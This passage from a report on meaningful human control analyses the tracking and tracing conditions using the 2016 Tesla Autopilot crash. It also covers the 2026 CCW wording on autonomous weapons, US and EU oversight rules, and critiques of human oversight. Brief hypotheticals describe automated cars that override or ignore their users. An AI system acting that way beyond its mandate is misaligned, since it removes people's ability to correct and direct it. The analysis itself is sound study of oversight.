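Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will have to answer for it, but they lack training and overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups know everything that tracing requires, but tracing still fails because no individual knows all of it. A good briefing might fix this, much as a telephone would help Ines and Paul at the furnace.

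It is less clear how deep the understanding must go. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether someone needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves, and notes that the account deliberately leaves this open. Knowing how the system typically behaves seems enough for most purposes. Few drivers can explain how their brakes work, but they understand enough if they know the car's stopping distance on a wet road.

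Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to operate the system. Someone who understands a system, and sends it only where it will respond to her reasons, can have meaningful control over it while she is asleep or a thousand miles away. The relevant person may also be a designer or a legislator who never touches it.

### The white truck

In 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a white truck crossed the road ahead. The car's sensors failed to recognise the truck, which the software reportedly took for part of the sky, and the driver died in the crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) use press reports to discuss the case in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. Autopilot was an SAE level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla argued that the car had behaved as its limited abilities allowed and that the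 driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

Tracing looks weak here. The driver may have had too little training or experience to know what the car could miss, or how poorly people supervise a car that nearly drives itself. The name "Autopilot" may also have misled him about how much was still his job. The manufacturer may know the limits of its cars very well and use its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. If that is what happened, responsibility fell to a driver who did not understand the car, while the people who did understand it did not regard themselves as responsible.

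That verdict depends on how strictly we read the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone "is in the position to understand" that others may rightly blame him. A Tesla engineer was surely in that position, regardless of the terms and conditions. Tracing may therefore have held on a literal reading, but it probably failed on a stricter one that requires somebody to actually accept the responsibility.

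Tracking also gives a mixed result. The car responded very well to the driver's use of the controls, and if he had braked in time, it would have stopped. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that. It could not detect the truck. It also could not detect that he was not going to intervene. If it could have, it might have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road after he had ignored its warnings.

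We can change the story so that only tracking holds. Suppose the car recognises trucks against any sky and pulls over when its driver stops responding. Its maker bought the software from a firm that has since closed, and nobody can now work out its limits. The car tracks the driver's wish to arrive safely, but nobody has the understanding that tracing requires. This may do no harm for years, until the authorities introduce a new kind of road sign and no one knows that the car cannot read it. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, tracing is meant to provide people who can prevent harm as well as someone to blame afterwards.

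Now suppose the driver is the engineer who designed the sensors. She knows that they can miss a white truck against a bright sky, and that people will rightly blame her if she relies on them and hits one. She is late for a meeting, so she answers emails while the car drives, and it hits a truck. Tracing holds because she understood the car and her responsibility for it, but tracking fails because the car could not respond to her wish to arrive safely.

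Finally, suppose the same engineer sends the car out empty, hoping to wreck it for the insurance money, and chooses this road because she knows what the car will miss. The crash is now what she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot distinguish lawful targets. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are. Both conditions should hold for the engineer too. Whether a machine tracks reasons therefore depends partly on what its user is trying to do. A system can also be under meaningful human control and do something terrible, which they accept.

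### Reasons near and far

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a driver has many reasons at once. He steers right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day. They arrange these reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences what the system does.

| Kind of reason | Example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | To brake now | Driver |
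| Manoeuvre | To overtake the van | Driver |
| Plan | To get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Norm | To stop and help after a crash | Legislators and other authorities |
| Value | That people should not die on the roads | Society |

The top three rows come from the psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into operational, tactical and strategic tasks. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think his model makes control too easy to achieve, since a passenger might count as in control just because the car is heading for the address she chose. They add norms and values from the philosophy of action. Nearer reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, while those further away explain it only through nearer ones. Only the order matters, so even if someone steering a rover on Mars has to wait about 14 minutes for it to turn, her intention to avoid a crater is still nearer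 than her plan to explore the valley.

The scale makes tracking a matter of degree, because a system can respond well to some reasons and badly to others. The car in the 2016 crash responded well to the driver's immediate intentions but badly to his plan to arrive safely. A car from 1960 would have done the same, but nobody expects such a car to protect its driver's plans while he ignores the road. An automated car encourages the driver to leave the driving to it, so it has to respond to reasons that he used to act on himself. Responding to them well takes better automation, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, as Shneiderman had argued for human control generally.

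They use two rules to illustrate how a designer might apply the scale. A car should respond to a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one, and it should respond to the nearest reason that passes this test. Lucy, who dislikes automation, drives herself home through dense fog. The car lets her drive until it has to swerve round a wreck she has not seen. It swerves because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to keep going straight. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help, because a legal duty to rescue takes priority over his plan to go home.

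John's car is under meaningful human control, but John is not the human who controls it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend building such cars and say other rules could give drivers more freedom.

The two rules also assume that more distant reasons are more important, which is not always true. Suppose a child runs into the road and John can avoid her only by crossing a solid line, which the law forbids. Under these rules, the car should not swerve, because John's intention conflicts with a more distant norm. But it should not stay in the lane either, because that conflicts with the value of human life, which is more distant still. We could repair the rules by starting with the most distant reason and discarding whatever conflicts with it, which would remove the ban on crossing the line before the car evaluated John's intention. This works only because somebody judged human life more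 important than traffic law and therefore placed it further along the scale.

The scale also doesn't provide a single measure of how much control people have. One car might respond to every turn of the wheel but fail to detect trucks, while another protects its passengers' plans but doesn't respond to the wheel. Neither car tracks reasons better overall unless we decide how much each kind of reason matters, as with Ines's understanding and Paul's key.

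Researchers have nevertheless begun to measure meaningful human control. Calvert describes a model that scores how much of it each person connected with an automated car can exert. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people drive partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), other researchers used tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. Interviews can reveal what drivers expect of a car and whether they understand it, but someone still has to test whether the car behaves as they expect.

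### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to the relevant reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four more concrete properties:

- moral domain: the system has explicit limits on the situations in which it may morally operate, and stays within them
- compatible pictures: the people and the AI system have suitable and compatible representations of each other and of the situation
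- matched responsibility: a person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system
- explicit links: the system's actions are clearly connected to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility

The 2016 crash raises doubts about at least the first three. A stricter domain might have kept the car off roads that trucks can cross. The driver may have overestimated the car, and the car had no accurate model of the driver, since it could not detect that he was not going to act. He also carried most of the responsibility, although the car made it hard for him to supervise it well.

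Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, though having all four does not guarantee such control. They also expect an improvement in any of them to improve tracking or tracing, which seems too optimistic. If a manufacturer restricted its cars to the easiest roads, drivers would intervene less often and, as Bainbridge warned, would be less ready when they had to. The loss of skill could outweigh the benefit of the easier roads.

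### Actual reasons and good reasons

People often act for reasons that are not good ones. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason, made up of her belief and her wish to stay dry, but no normative reason, meaning a fact that counts in favour of taking it. Veluwenkamp points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that the tracking condition does not specify which kind of reason a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

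Veluwenkamp thinks tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory it comes from does. A drug addict has motivating reasons for taking another dose and acts on them very reliably. Fischer and Ravizza deny that he has guidance control because he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, he would pass their test. (Some philosophers hold that all normative reasons depend on a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so a system should still not track her actual ones.)

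His conclusion creates a further problem for the account:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
2. Tracking is an important part of how it tells us this.
3. If all normative reasons are reasons for everyone, tracking them cannot tell us who is responsible.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all normative reasons are reasons for everyone.

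According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same reasons. If I should visit my mother because it would make her happy, anyone who could make her equally happy has the same reason to visit her, whereas if I should go because she is *my* mother, the reason belongs to me in particular. For a utilitarian, then, a car that tracks good reasons tracks the driver's, the designer's and the regulator's reasons equally. The difficulty also arises without utilitarianism. Almost everyone had a reason to want the Tesla to avoid the truck, so even if it had responded to that reason, we could not have inferred from this who was in control.

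Motivating reasons do not have this problem, because one person's wishes can change while everyone else's stay the same. Suppose the driver begins to prefer a slower, safer ride while the designer and the regulator keep their preferences. If the car slows down, it is tracking the driver. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which accepts Veluwenkamp's point, also treats tracking as a matter of how a system would behave if the reasons were different.

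Veluwenkamp suggests three ways defenders of the account could respond. They could deny that all normative reasons are reasons for everyone, but they would then have to reject many widely held moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza for support. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to ensure that the system behaves well. He prefers this last option.

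Kozlovski objects that a system that tracks only good reasons could be intolerable. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One reply is that designers can exclude a passenger's choice of destination from the moral domain, so that the car does not evaluate it. A simpler reply is that a passenger's right to decide where to go is itself a good reason for the car to take him there, even when he decides badly. A car that tracked good reasons properly would respond to this one, but might still refuse to run over his neighbour's flowers.

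The unlawful attack is harder for Veluwenkamp to accommodate. On his reading, the commander's weapon is outside meaningful human control because it doesn't track good reasons, even though it does exactly what she wants. That seems a strange use of "control". It would be clearer to ask separately whether a system responds to somebody's actual reasons and whether it responds to good ones. The weapon responds to the commander's actual reasons, so it is under somebody's control, and its failure to respond to good reasons doesn't excuse her.

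### A machine that follows good reasons by itself

Suppose a country's cars drive impeccably by any reasonable moral standard but don't respond to what anyone wants. If parliament voted for slower traffic, the cars would slow down only if slower traffic really were better. One engineer understands the cars perfectly and accepts that people may blame her for what they do, but she can't alter or stop them. The cars track good reasons and we can trace their behaviour to her, so they meet both conditions as Veluwenkamp reads them. But nobody controls the cars on Dennett's definition, because nobody can choose what state to put them in.

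Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the two conditions are necessary for meaningful human control but may not be sufficient. That is true, but it leaves open what else is needed. They could add that the engineer exercised control when she designed the cars, like the cheat who weights the lottery balls. That reply works for whatever she could foresee, but after thirty years of new roads and laws, it would be a stretch to say she still controls the cars.

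A better reply uses their claim about tracing that there should always be people "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. The engineer is not capable of this, so tracing fails on a strict reading. But their formal definition mentions only understanding, so they would have to add the ability to act to it.

Reading tracking in terms of actual reasons would also help, since the cars respond to nobody's actual reasons, but a system could then satisfy tracking by serving a criminal. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to recognise and act on the right reasons. This description fits the good-reasons reading well and explains why that reading is not enough for control. A car can be aligned with what is good for its passengers even if none of them can change where it goes.

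### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons don't always settle a choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, yet they are not equally good. If they were, an extra €100 a year for lawyers should settle the choice, and it doesn't. Kozlovski calls this underdetermination and thinks it is common. He argues that if a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, the weighing will often give no result.

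He gives the example of an officer who faces a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. She could negotiate or punish the soldiers, and has to consider justice, deterrence, reconciliation and the state of her troops. He regards it as absurd for a program to give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, because there is no unit for measuring them. Restricting the program to good reasons would not help, since good reasons often leave a choice open. A moral domain could exclude some considerations, but the rest might still conflict.

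His criticism of the scale of reasons is only partly fair. He suggests that the scale requires a numerical value for each reason, whereas Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the order matters. The order does not solve the problem either, because conflicting reasons are often equally distant. Suppose a hospital has one donor organ and two suitable patients. Anna has waited longer, and Ben has young children. Both facts matter because of general norms about fairness and need, and neither norm is nearer than the other.

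The best reply is that tracking can allow more than one right answer. It could require only that a system never choose an option that the reasons rule out, and that it change its choice if they later rule that choice out. If software recommends Anna and she then becomes too ill for surgery, it should switch to Ben. Fischer and Ravizza require no more than this of people. A woman who becomes a clarinettist responds to reasons, even though she could reasonably have become a lawyer.

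This reply works better for a single choice than for thousands. Suppose the software always resolves close cases in favour of the younger patient. Each recommendation is defensible, but over 1,000 close cases the older patient never gets the organ. The tie-breaking rule has created a policy that no one controls if no one knowingly chose the rule.

Kozlovski mentions two ways to make such choices, but both need more work before designers could use them in a system under meaningful human control. If the difficulty comes from vagueness, someone can arbitrarily adopt a more precise standard, such as a definition of "need" that counts children. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes instead that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing herself to it. A hospital could openly adopt a precise standard and let its software apply it. Chang's kind of commitment seems to require a person,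 so the software would have to refer close cases to a doctor. Kozlovski warns that a system that made no recommendations in close cases might be of little use if such cases were common.

Underdetermination also affects tracing. If a doctor tells Ben's family that Anna got the organ because she had waited longer, the doctor has given a reason for choosing Anna but not for choosing her over Ben. Kozlovski argues that to answer for the decision, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built into the software.

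Sometimes the reasons do not exist in advance. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) considers people who make creative works with generative AI and discover what they want as they go. It proposes that the process should leave them room to form, test and revise their reasons, and that the system's output should change as their reasons do. This suits a person who can look at each draft and ask for another, but it would be little help when a car has two seconds to avoid a truck.

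### Naming someone who could have done nothing

A company that sells automated cars could appoint a "responsible officer", train her thoroughly in how they work, and have her sign a statement that she will answer for any crash. If she has no authority over the cars, her appointment should not satisfy the tracing condition. But it might satisfy the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, because she understands both how the cars work and that she will have to answer for crashes.

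Kozlovski argues that tracing requires more than naming someone arbitrarily. The responsible person must have suitable training, and the system must make it technically feasible for her to act. The officer also does not meet Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' requirement that responsibility match authority, so the company would have to give her more authority or less of the blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that if a person on a software team remains nominally responsible while someone else has operational control, the mismatch is part of the organisation's design.

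A better version of tracing would require that, at some time before the harm, the same person understood the danger, knew that they would have to answer for it, and could have done something to prevent it. That power need not last until the harm occurs. Like the drunk driver, an engineer who cannot stop a car on the road may have had an earlier chance to prevent the crash, in her case by delaying the car's release. But if she left the company in February and learned of a fault in March, she never had the knowledge and the power to fix it at the same time.

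Applied to the 2016 crash, this version shifts attention from the driver towards the manufacturer. The driver could have braked, but he may not have understood what the car could fail to detect. The car's designers, if they knew how easily drivers stop paying attention, could have made it slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings.

Several people may pass even this stricter test, including a designer, a manager who approved the release and an official who allowed the car on the road. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that facts about who caused what and who knew what cannot settle whom to trace an outcome to, and that we also need norms about who ought to have acted. Kuilman suggests that when a designer encourages users to behave in a certain way without forcing them to, responsibility for this influence lies mainly with those who profit from it. That may be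 a fair way to assign responsibility, but it does not identify who had control. A shareholder who profits from every car sold may know nothing about its sensors and have no say in how it drives.

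## The human control that law and weapons policy demand

Tracking and tracing were an attempt to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase already in political use. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on killer robots. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and the group asked what this would mean for a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. Article 36 answered that somebody must have meaningful control over each attack.

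The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, probably in part because people with quite different views could accept it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a more favorable explanation from the disarmament researcher Kerstin Vignard. She thought "control" was more precise than talk of a person in the loop and less passive than "judgment", while "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of that control. By November 2015, nine states had called for fully autonomous weapons to be banned before anyone used them.

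Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Most members agree that people should keep some control over choosing and attacking targets, but they disagree about how much.

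### Three answers to how much control is enough

Suppose a navy has a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives on it. Sari (2026) names the Israeli Harpy and HAROP as existing examples. The navy's munition looks for a type of radar that the enemy mounts on patrol boats and trucks, and it can stay in the air for six hours. It searches the open sea on one mission and a town on another.

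Some lawyers and philosophers would require a person to approve each attack. Peter Asaro, for one, thinks an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The munition would have to find a radar, send back a picture and wait, whether over the sea or the town. The operator could then use the latest information, and it would be clear who decided. But the enemy may jam the link, and an operator who sees only a blurred picture may approve everything. A strict version of the rule would also make it hard to defend a ship against missiles that arrive within seconds.

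*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) sets a standard that a commander can meet before launch. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it effectively. Nobody has to approve the weapon's final dive, so the decision to use it can be part of a planned operation in which many people share control.

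How long a decision stays informed depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose civilian boats whose radar the munition could mistake for its target enter the search area at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived *t* hours after the commander last checked is

1 − e^(−*t*/20)

which is about 2.5% after half an hour and 26% after six hours. In the town, people walk within range of the blast once every five minutes on average. The chance that somebody has done so since the last check is 18% after one minute and 63% after five. A commander might therefore know enough to send the munition over the sea for half an hour, but not for six. Over the town, she would hardly ever know enough, unless the radar stood inside a closed base.

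Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would have states settle the required level of control in advance. They want a person to be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon, to be accountable for the attack, and to make the moral decision to use force. They use a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
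2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software chooses a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software chooses a target, and a person has limited time to veto it.
5. Software chooses a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

By default, they would require one of the top two levels. States could agree on exceptions based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Their clearest exception is a system that only defends against incoming missiles and shells, where a veto may be enough. An operator would therefore have to choose the radar herself when the munition is over the town. She would also have to do so at sea, because the munition is attacking rather than defending, unless states had agreed on an exception for warships in empty waters.

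Over the town, all three answers would normally lead to someone looking at the target shortly before the attack. They differ more at sea, where approving each attack would add the least. Horowitz and Scharre's standard fits the facts of each mission better than a fixed rule can, but it relies on the judgement of a commander who wants to launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would be easier for outsiders to check but cruder, since an exception for the open sea might still apply after a fishing fleet arrived.

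### The wording of September 2026

The CCW's expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", a text that a later treaty or declaration could use. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Whether someone could exercise such judgement and control before the weapon had selected a target was unclear, a question that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records from the 2025 talks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states wanted binding language that would apply throughout a weapon's life.

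In the last week of talks, the group's Dutch chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Israel's concern that the old phrase, read as a single idea, suggested that a person had to control the weapon continuously while it operated. It also records the United Kingdom's statement that people were only one of the means of control that armed forces use. "Human" can apply to both nouns in the old phrase, but applies only to judgement in the new one. A software limit on where a munition may search could then count as control, with a person's judgement needed only to set the limit.

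Portugal had argued that control must itself be human. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Bangladesh warned that allowing people to exercise it "directly or indirectly" could reduce their role to a formality.

Another proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a middle position, saying that those laws do not necessarily require direct control over a weapon but do require its users to control its effects in a particular attack. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

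The ICRC's view is close to the idea that a person can give up control of a task and keep control of the result. It also explains why the same munition is acceptable in one place and not in another. A commander who knows what is in the search area can limit the munition's effects by restricting the area and the time. The ICRC also wanted to limit such weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. This would exclude a school, which becomes a lawful target if soldiers use it as a barracks, but they may have left by the time the munition arrives.

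The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though it stopped the clock and talked on into the night. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the central requirement is control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. The report requires that the people exercising this control and judgement be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

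Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had listed the draft's measures for human control. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon. The measures would limit its targets, the time, space and scale of its operation, and the number of attacks. Only a person could change the targets or the mission, and the weapon could be deactivated. Canada did not regard such measures as obligations that must all be met together, while the ICRC considered them a minimum.

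Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on late changes. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These deletions matter for control because a commander can anticipate a weapon's effects only if the weapon is predictable enough. The requirement that people understand the weapon's expected effects may indirectly restore some of what was deleted.

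Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put on record its interpretation that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye also said that a weapon could act autonomously within limits a person had authorised.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also leaves room for disagreement. The chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It distinguishes a specific group of targets that the people planning the attack have identified from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A munition may fall outside the definition if officers pick out a particular flotilla and it can attack only those boats, but it falls inside if they tell it to attack any boat with a certain radar.

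### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, which was enough to block it because the CCW decides by consensus.

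Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the group will continue to develop an instrument on applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and will recommend its legal form in 2028. It could become a binding protocol to the CCW or something weaker. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

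The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. In Anews, it pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters of a treaty could start negotiations there, but they could not make the main military powers take part.

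### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Under these laws, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. It also thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

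Existing law would forbid the munition's mission over the town if the commander could not distinguish the radar from what surrounded it. A special rule would add nothing in that case, and in others it might forbid lawful attacks, such as one on a warship in empty waters. It might also go out of date as sensors improved. A state could sign a treaty and then secretly change its weapons' software, a change that inspectors would find harder to detect than a stockpile of mines.

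Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves too much to the attacker's interpretation. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Two navies could send the same munition over the same town, one for a minute and one for six hours, and each could claim that its commander had exercised enough judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also argues that states should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice.

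The difference is like that between a law against dangerous driving and a speed limit. A speed limit forbids some safe driving, but drivers know what it requires and the police can check whether they obey it. States have already accepted specific rules for mines and blinding lasers, although general law already applied to them. A rule that no such munition may search a populated area for longer than a few minutes without approval would be just as definite. The ICRC thinks existing law already requires control over a weapon's effects, but still wants a treaty to specify how.

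That seems a good case for specific rules, though not necessarily for rejecting anything short of a treaty. A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have more options than a binding treaty or nothing. Published national rules with limits on time and area would constrain a navy more than a treaty that only repeated "control and human judgment". But a state can withdraw its own policy at any time, and may be most tempted to do so during a war.

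### US policy and the EU's AI Act

In 2012, the US Department of Defense adopted its own phrase in Directive 3000.09, which requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States explained that it preferred "judgment" because an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but approve its suggestions by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. This is a fair point, but judgment without control is just as bad, as when a commander rightly concludes that an attack should stop but has no way to stop it.

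The word "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the mission, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend, but the directive omits the default they propose. It does not require anyone to approve each attack, but its requirements on design and testing are more definite. Senior officials must also review some weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, or stop or request further instructions.

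Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while they are in use. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants and that police use to assess evidence. The provider of such a system must enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

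These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

We can compare the three texts using Nyholm's five aspects of control. Several entries for the UN text come from the draft.

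| Aspect | UN elements (2026) | US directive (2023) | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Use complies with the law of armed conflict | Attacks fit the commander's intentions | Oversight reduces risks to health, safety and rights |
| Understanding | People can understand the expected effects | Trained operators can understand the controls | Overseers understand abilities and limits |
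| Monitoring | Chain of command oversees the weapon (draft) | Weapon shows its status | Overseers monitor operation |
| Intervention | Someone can deactivate the weapon (draft) | Operators can deactivate functions | Overseers can override or stop the system |
| Change | Only a person alters targets or mission (draft) | New tests follow changes | No power for overseers to alter the system |

Article 14 describes in most detail what the person in charge must be able to do, while the US directive focuses more on whether the machine stays within its limits. Both mostly regulate design, and a system that allows human control may still have nobody exercising it. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of the three texts sets a minimum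 success rate for the people in charge.

### One phrase for several demands

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects in *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023) that "meaningful human control" covers several different demands. The weapons debate supports him, since Article 36 wanted control over each attack, the ICRC wants control over effects, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to respond to reasons and someone to be accountable for it.

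A weapon can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. If the munition searches empty sea for ten minutes without a radio link, its commander controls its effects, but nobody approves the attack. If an operator approves an attack on the town after seeing a blurred picture, she has made the decision but can hardly limit the attack's effects. Judging only whether each munition is under meaningful human control would not show which demand it fails.

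Open terms are common in law and can still be useful. Drivers, for example, must take "reasonable care", which means different things in fog and in sunshine. But courts have decided thousands of cases about reasonable care, while very few ever consider how a navy used a loitering munition. Türkiye's statement shows how states can agree to a phrase while recording what they think it does not require.

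Often, someone can answer for an attack only if she could foresee and limit its effects, which is a good reason to want all the demands for human control met. But this doesn't settle what a navy should do when the demands conflict, as when waiting for approval would let a missile through. A rule would be clearer if it specified which demand it was making, such as a decision on each target or a limit on the search area.

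### Tasks that people cannot perform

Ben Green makes a more practical objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies require. They tend to rely on an algorithm when it is wrong and override it when it is right. He thinks the policies do harm because they make governments' use of faulty algorithms acceptable and shift blame to the officials who were supposed to catch the errors.

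The final version of Article 14 came after his study, and its drafters mention people's tendency to over-rely on machines. But knowing about this tendency does not enable someone to resist it. Even if a hospital warned Rosa about it every morning, she would still have too many morphine pumps to check.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people are worse at some tasks than others. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who outperformed the AI system on their own did even better with its help. Someone who can't spot an individual wrong decision may still notice that a system has started rejecting every applicant from one town. A stop button also costs little and may occasionally prevent a disaster. These replies support giving people particular tasks that they have shown they can do, but not a general duty to oversee.

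Green accepts much of this. He proposes that a public body should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as the body proposes. The public would review that case before the body could use the algorithm. A hospital could get such evidence by planting wrong doses among Rosa's requests, and a navy could get it by showing its operators pictures of fishing boats, though the navy would be much less willing to publish the results.

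## How control is lost and who is then responsible

According to Chin and colleagues, an agent must meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set and change its goals. Its loop of sensing, deciding and acting must work. It must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances (Ashby's requisite variety), and the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. If any condition fails, the agent loses at least some control. A navy can therefore test its operators thoroughly and still lose control of its weapons later, because a sensor ices over or two officers pursue different aims.

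### One failure of each condition

In an example from Chin and colleagues, a tourist driving to the airport runs into heavy traffic. He could save his holiday by taking another road, booking a later flight or travelling tomorrow, but he refuses to change his route, misses the flight and loses the holiday. His car works and goes where he steers it, but he does not replace a goal that no longer serves him. He only used his control badly if he could have changed his mind, as a stubborn man could, but he lost control if he could not, as perhaps in a panic.

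In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The readings became unreliable, and the crew eventually lost control of the aircraft completely and crashed into the Atlantic. The control loop first failed at sensing, but a loop can also fail at deciding or acting. An exhausted truck driver may see an obstacle but not decide to avoid it, and a doctor may choose the right antibiotic but get it to the patient too late.

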